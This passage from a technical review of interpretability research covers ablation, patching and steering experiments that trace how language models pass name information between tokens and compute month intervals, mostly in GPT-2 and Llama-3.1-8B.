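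A core at END alone did not account for the behavior. In GPT-2 small, Schiffman found that seven dimensions after the ninth block were sufficient, with an AUC of 1.00. Reversing them about their mean made the model give the wrong name almost every time, but removing them still left an AUC of 0.95. In the other models, removal left an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00.

Schiffman then extracted a core at each of the two tokens, using a sweep over depth to find candidate layers and ablations on the extraction prompts to set the core sizes. On new sentences with new names, keeping both cores gave an AUC above 0.99 in every model (see table).

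| Model | S2 core after block | END core after block | Dimensions (S2 + END) | Both removed | S2 core flipped | END core flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 14 + 2 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 12 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 12 + 37 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 Large | 17 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 24 + 38 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 23 of 32 | 32 + 35 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
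| Gemma-2 9B | 13 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 64 + 79 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24 of 64 | 56 of 64 | 60 + 48 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Flipping either core reverses the answer, while removing both weakens the choice but does not quite reduce it to chance. On the extraction prompts, removing both left 0.53–0.55, compared with 0.98–1.00 for random subspaces of the same sizes, so the two cores together are load-bearing by the definition used here. Removing the same number of principal components had less effect, leaving 0.64–1.00.

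Schiffman's controls make it unlikely that the END core simply holds the finished answer in the three GPT-2 models, though it comes late enough to do so. Removing each prompt's unembedding direction at both sites left an AUC of at least 0.98. In GPT-2 small, the END core also lies just after the blocks with the S-inhibition heads and before those with the main name movers. Wu and colleagues could patch the repeated name's position at this same point, but could patch the name itself only later.

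*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) suggests what the END core might contain. Merullo et al. found that most of the signal each S-inhibition head sends to one name mover lies along a single direction. By setting a head's output to different points along this direction, they could turn the name mover's attention away from either the first or the second name, regardless of the prompt. The signal therefore encodes a position in the list of names, which may be why two dimensions at END are enough in GPT-2 small.

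### How the two cores are linked

To test whether the END core gets its content from the S2 core, Schiffman fitted a linear operator A on ordinary runs, without any intervention. With z_S and z_E for the coordinates of the stream in the two cores, and bars for their averages, the prediction is

predicted z_E = z̄_E + A(z_S − z̄_S)

A second linear map turns the predicted END coordinates into a preference between the names. The two maps predicted the right name almost perfectly on new prompts, using only the S2 core as input.

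Good prediction doesn't prove a causal link, because both cores might depend on something else in the prompt. To test for a causal link, Schiffman replaced the S2 core's content with that of the partner prompt, let the model continue running, and measured how the END core changed. The operator A, which had never been fitted to such swaps, explained 87% of the change in GPT-2 small and 61–83% in the other models. An operator fitted to shuffled pairs explained about 0%.

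A left 55–78% less error than the best prediction in which every swap pushes the END core along one fixed direction, toward one name or the other. The END core must therefore also respond to finer differences in what S2 holds. Some of these may involve the names themselves. To reverse the answer by editing the S2 core, Schiffman had to add both a general mark for the change of role and the difference between the two names, because neither worked reliably alone.

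The swap shows that the model computes the later core's content at least partly from the earlier core, which is the causal condition for a handoff. This establishes that information moves between positions, but not that its direction changes. The cores lie at different tokens, so attention must carry the information from S2 to END, and it could write it along the same directions at END. A converts coordinates in one basis to coordinates in another, so it would predict equally well in either case. The cores in GPT-2 small can't be identical, since one has 14 dimensions and the other has two, but the smaller could lie inside the larger. Patching the S2 basis at END, and the END basis at S2, would help determine whether the direction changes.

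Not all the information passes from one core to the other. In GPT-2 small, removing the S2 core alone reduced AUC to 0.52 on the extraction prompts, so nearly all the information in that model seems to depend on it. Removing the END core alone left AUC at 0.83, perhaps because later attention can still read S2 directly. In the other five models, removing the S2 core left AUC at 0.76–0.88, so some information reaches the answer without going through that core. An experimenter could measure the share that passes through both cores by removing the S2 core and restoring the END core's original content.

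Schiffman also transferred A from one model to another, using linear maps that aligned the corresponding cores on shared prompts. A transferred operator explained 60% of the target's END response on average, compared with 77% for the target's own. Excluding GPT-2 small as a target, which has only two dimensions to predict, lowers the 60% average to about 55%. The transfer is evidence that the six models relate similar content at the two sites. But if both cores in one model match those in another up to a linear map, an operator that predicts one core from the other should transfer too, even if the models use different attention heads.

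## Relations among months in Llama-3.1-8B

Schiffman's two cores for the name task lie at different tokens, so information could pass from one to the other without changing direction. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, tested for a handoff directly by following two quantities at a single token and checking whether the later one depends on the earlier one. They used pretrained models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and can spread over many blocks what a four-layer transformer would have to do in one or two, so the results can't show that small models work the same way.

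### An interval that the prompt never states

The prompts say that a conference runs between, for example, January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same length of time as between May 13 and a date that the model has to supply. The next word should be "July". Let A, B and C be the three months in the prompt, numbered from 0 to 11. The interval is B − A, here two months, and the answer is

D = C + B − A (mod 12)

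The count starts again after December, and the model has to infer the interval from A and B.

Arora and colleagues ran all 12³ = 1,728 combinations of three months in ten versions of the prompt, which differed in names, types of event and days. Llama-3.1-8B's top prediction was correct 62.2% of the time, and the correct month was among its top three 85.4% of the time. They scored most experiments by this top-3 accuracy. Random guessing among the months would give 25%. The scores exclude prompts in which two of the three months are the same. Every intervention changes the residual stream only at the last token, after a chosen block.

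### Splitting the stream into terms

To separate the interval from the answer, Arora and colleagues write the last token's stream as a sum:

h(A, B, C) = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

Here μ is the average stream over all combinations of months. The single-variable term h_A is the average stream for a given A, minus μ. The A–B term is what the pair adds beyond the two months separately:

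h_AB = (average over C, with A and B fixed) − μ − h_A − h_B

The other single-variable and pair terms follow the same pattern, and the three-way term h_ABC is whatever remains. Statisticians call this a functional ANOVA decomposition. Its terms always add up exactly to the original stream.

Take a calendar with only two months, 0 and 1, and a single coordinate of the stream. Suppose that after averaging over C the coordinate has the values in the third column:

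| A | B | Coordinate | μ | h_A | h_B | h_AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 14 | 13 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

For A = 0 and B = 1, the coordinate is 14 and the overall mean is 13. The rows with A = 0 average 12, so h_A is −1. The rows with B = 1 average 13, so h_B is 0. The A–B term is therefore 14 − 13 + 1 − 0 = 2. This term is −2 when the months match and 2 when they differ, so it depends only on the interval.

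Anything in the stream that depends only on the answer, D, must appear in the three-way term, because if A and B stay fixed while C runs through the calendar, D takes every value once and its contribution averages to a constant. Likewise, anything that depends only on the interval from A to B, counted modulo 12, must appear in the A–B term. A coordinate that stored the ordinary difference between the two month numbers, which runs from −11 to 11, would instead be the sum of a part that depends on A and a part that depends on B, so it would contribute nothing to the A–B term, and removing that term would leave it in place.

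Arora and colleagues measured the fraction of each term's squared length that depends only on the matching quantity, which is the interval B − A for the A–B term and the answer for the three-way term. For a random term, this fraction would be about 0.09 for a pair of months and 0.008 for all three. The A–B term depends strongly on the interval and continues to through the rest of the network. The three-way term starts to depend on the answer only around layers 17–18, where its share of the variation between prompts also rises sharply. The A–B term's share of that variation peaks at layer 15 and begins to fall around layers 17–18.

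The B–C and C–A terms also depend on their own differences, although the task requires neither. In control prompts that listed three months and asked for the second, the pair terms showed the same structure but made up only a small share of the variation. This structure can therefore arise simply because several months occur in the same prompt. The three-way term stayed close to zero in the control prompts.

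### Removing one term, or keeping only one

To find out which terms the model uses, Arora and colleagues subtracted one interaction term at a time from the last token's stream. Separately, they replaced the whole stream with μ plus one term. The table shows how top-3 accuracy changed.

| Intervention at the last token | Layers 15–17 | Layer 18 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the A–B term | largest loss | smaller loss |
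| Remove the three-way term | little loss | sharp loss |
| Remove the B–C or C–A term | little loss | little loss |
| Keep μ and the A–B term | close to the intact model | sharp loss |
| Keep μ and the three-way term | about as low as with μ alone | better than the intact model |
| Keep μ and the B–C or C–A term | about as low as with μ alone | about as low as with μ alone |

Keeping only μ erases everything the last token holds about the particular months in the prompt. The months' own tokens remain intact, and later attention can read them again, so accuracy with μ alone measures how much the model can recompute. The model can recover when the erasure is in an early layer, but much less so from layer 14 or 15 onward.

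At layers 15–17, the model can still answer with only μ and the A–B term. Neither contains information about the month C, so C must reach the last token later. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) reports a similar order in the same model for questions that state the interval, such as which month is six months after August. The interval reached the last token at layer 15, and the starting month seemed to arrive through attention in layer 18. This would also explain why keeping only the A–B term fails from layer 18 onward, since the model would already have brought in C and the intervention would delete it. The failure doesn't show that the interval has moved to other directions.

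These experiments compare both terms at the same depth, which many layer sweeps don't do. Removing the A–B term does more damage than removing the three-way term at layers 15–17, and less from layer 18 on. Repair can't explain why removing the A–B term becomes less harmful at later layers, because repair would make it more harmful there. The interval can still be read from the A–B term after that term has lost much of its importance.

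The evidence that the model doesn't use the other pair terms is less clear because those terms are smaller. In one version of the prompt at layer 15, the A–B vectors had an average length of about 3.3 for pairs of different months, compared with 1.2 for B–C and 1.7 for C–A, so removing either of the smaller terms changes the stream much less. Arora and colleagues report no control that subtracts random vectors of the same length as the A–B vectors. The replacement experiment gives further support, since adding the B–C or C–A term to μ gave no clear benefit over μ alone.

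From layer 18 onward, keeping only μ and the three-way term made the model more accurate than leaving the stream intact. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other terms interfere with the computation in the last few layers. This is plausible because knowing one or two of the three months doesn't narrow down the answer, but these terms can still bias the prediction at a late layer, for example toward the month after C. The intervention is impractical for improving a single prediction, though, because computing the three-way term requires activations from all 1,728 combinations.

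### Changing the interval or the answer

Removing the A–B term shows that the model depends on it, but not that the model reads the interval from it. Arora and colleagues tested this by steering. At each layer, they averaged the A–B vectors for each interval, then took the difference between two intervals' averages and added it to the stream. If the model uses the interval, lengthening it by four months should move the answer four months later. With January, March and May in the prompt, the answer would change from July to November.

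Steering the interval worked best at layers 15–17. It became less effective around layers 17–18, where steering with the average three-way vectors for different answers began to work. The effects varied smoothly with the size of the added vector. Arora and colleagues scored the effects by comparing the target month's logit with the third-highest logit among the other tokens.

The ablation, replacement and steering experiments were repeated on seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The domains were months, weekdays and musical notes, plus hours in the two Llama models. In all 23 combinations of model and domain, removing the A–B term caused damage at an earlier depth than removing the three-way term. Removing either of the other pair terms had little or no effect. The change was sharp in most models and spread over several layers in the two Gemma models.

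This replication makes it unlikely that the order depends on one model or one set of words. It doesn't show whether each quantity keeps its direction, because Arora and colleagues computed new terms at every layer.

### Removing the interval before the answer appears

In a staged ablation, Arora and colleagues removed the A–B term at layer 15, let Llama-3.1-8B continue normally, and recalculated the three-way term at every later layer. In the intact model, the three-way term's dependence on the answer and its share of the variation both rise sharply near layer 18. After the ablation, neither rose sharply there. The term's dependence on the answer increased somewhat in later layers but never reached its normal level, and its share of the variation stayed far below normal.

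Part of this result follows from the loss of accuracy. Any information specific to the answer has to appear in the three-way term, so an intervention that makes the model lose the answer must eventually weaken that term's dependence on the answer. Subtracting large enough random vectors at layer 15 could have the same effect, but Arora and colleagues don't report that control for this test. They also didn't restore the three-way term at layer 18 to see whether accuracy would recover.

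The staged test also shows that the damage has interrupted the computation by layer 18, because the three-way term that normally appears there fails to develop. Steering makes general damage a less convincing explanation, because general damage wouldn't move the answer by the number of months the experimenter chose. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the model computes the answer from the interval at the last token. The case would be stronger if Arora and colleagues had also measured the three-way term after steering the interval.

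The staged test covers only months in Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence from the other models concerns the order in which the terms matter. Even in Llama, the earlier term supplies only part of the later content, because that content also depends on C. The model replaces an intermediate variable with a result rather than relaying one variable.

### The same directions or new ones?

Arora and colleagues call this result a causal handoff. The definition used here also requires the load-bearing subspace to change, which their experiments don't establish. Each term in the decomposition is a set of vectors, one for each combination of months that the term depends on, so removing a term subtracts different vectors for different prompts and doesn't delete a subspace.

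Two terms can even lie along the same direction. In the two-month example, h_A and h_AB are both values of one coordinate. Arora and colleagues prove that different terms are orthogonal, but only on average over all prompts. In the table, the products of h_A and h_AB are 2, −2, 2 and −2, which average to zero although the two terms share a direction. Similarly, block 18 could read the interval from a few directions and write the answer along the same ones, and the ablation, replacement and staged results could all look the same.

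The paper does not compare the span of the A–B term with that of the three-way term. It aligns subspaces only between domains, such as months and hours. When A–B vectors from prompts about hours replaced those in prompts about months, they restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the original vectors, without any adjustment. The three-way vectors transferred between months and hours in the Llama models, but rarely in the other combinations. A rotation fitted between 11-dimensional subspaces for months and hours, or 6-dimensional ones for weekdays and notes, improved their transfer considerably.

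This suggests that the interval lies in directions that several domains share, while the answer uses directions more specific to each domain. That would be a shift, but the three-way vectors could instead occupy the shared directions in a different arrangement for each domain, which a rotation would also correct. In the months domain, an experimenter could directly compare the 11 leading directions of the A–B term at layer 15 with those of the three-way term at layer 18. Two random 11-dimensional subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional stream would have an expected overlap of only 0.003. Patching each term's subspace at both layers would then show whether the directions the model depends on change along with the content.

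Feucht and colleagues found subspaces that would suit a similar comparison. They used DAS just before the MLP in layer 18 and found eight dimensions for the starting month, with an IIA of 93.4%, and eight for the stated interval, with an IIA of 97.5%. Just after the MLP, eight dimensions carried the resulting month with an IIA of 85.2%, while IIA for the starting month had fallen by about 80 percentage points. The content clearly changes within this MLP. They compared subspaces for the same variable across tasks, but did not compare the input subspaces with the output subspace.

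They also found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, do most of the addition. Zeroing their outputs lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. Each neuron has separate weights for reading from the stream and writing to it, so comparing the directions these neurons read with those they write could help show whether the MLP puts the result in new directions.

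### Is the late term already the finished answer?

For the model to answer correctly, the three-way vectors near the output must overlap with the readout directions for the twelve months. Arora and colleagues find that accuracy falls to near chance when they remove the three-way term there, and that answer steering works. Given this overlap, neither result is evidence of a special late computation.

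At layer 18 the answer is less likely to be in its final form, because 13 blocks remain. Feucht and colleagues patched activations at this layer from questions about months into ordinary sums, replacing the residual stream only within the combined output subspaces of the two tasks. When the source question was about six months after August, the model answered 14, because August is month 8 and 8 + 6 = 14. The model gave the predicted sum, sometimes with an extra 100, in more than 60% of such patches. The patch never raised the predicted probability of a month. If the subspace had already encoded "February" along the readout directions, the patch should have raised that month's logit directly. The conversion to a month seems to happen later, and linear probes reliably found the circular arrangement of the output months at the last token only from layers 22–25.

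Ordinary addition also appears to have a separate readout stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that MLPs 14–18 build a representation of the sum, while MLPs 19–27 and a few attention heads read it and write to the logits.

This evidence doesn't settle how the layer 18 vectors in the interval task relate to the readout. Feucht and colleagues found that the model distinguishes sums of 9 and 21 at this layer, although both correspond to September. Arora and colleagues found that the three-way term already depends on the month at the same layer. Both results can hold if the term still contains the unwrapped sum, because averaging the vectors for 9 and 21 can leave a vector that differs from those for other months. The model may also handle an inferred interval differently from a stated one. An experimenter could measure the overlap by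 projecting the readout directions for the twelve months out of the three-way vectors at layer 18 and testing whether the remainder still steers the answer.

The same experiments would be practical in a small transformer trained on the interval task, since there are only 1,728 combinations of months. The comparison with the readout directions would matter more there, because the network would have few layers between computing the answer and preparing it for the output.
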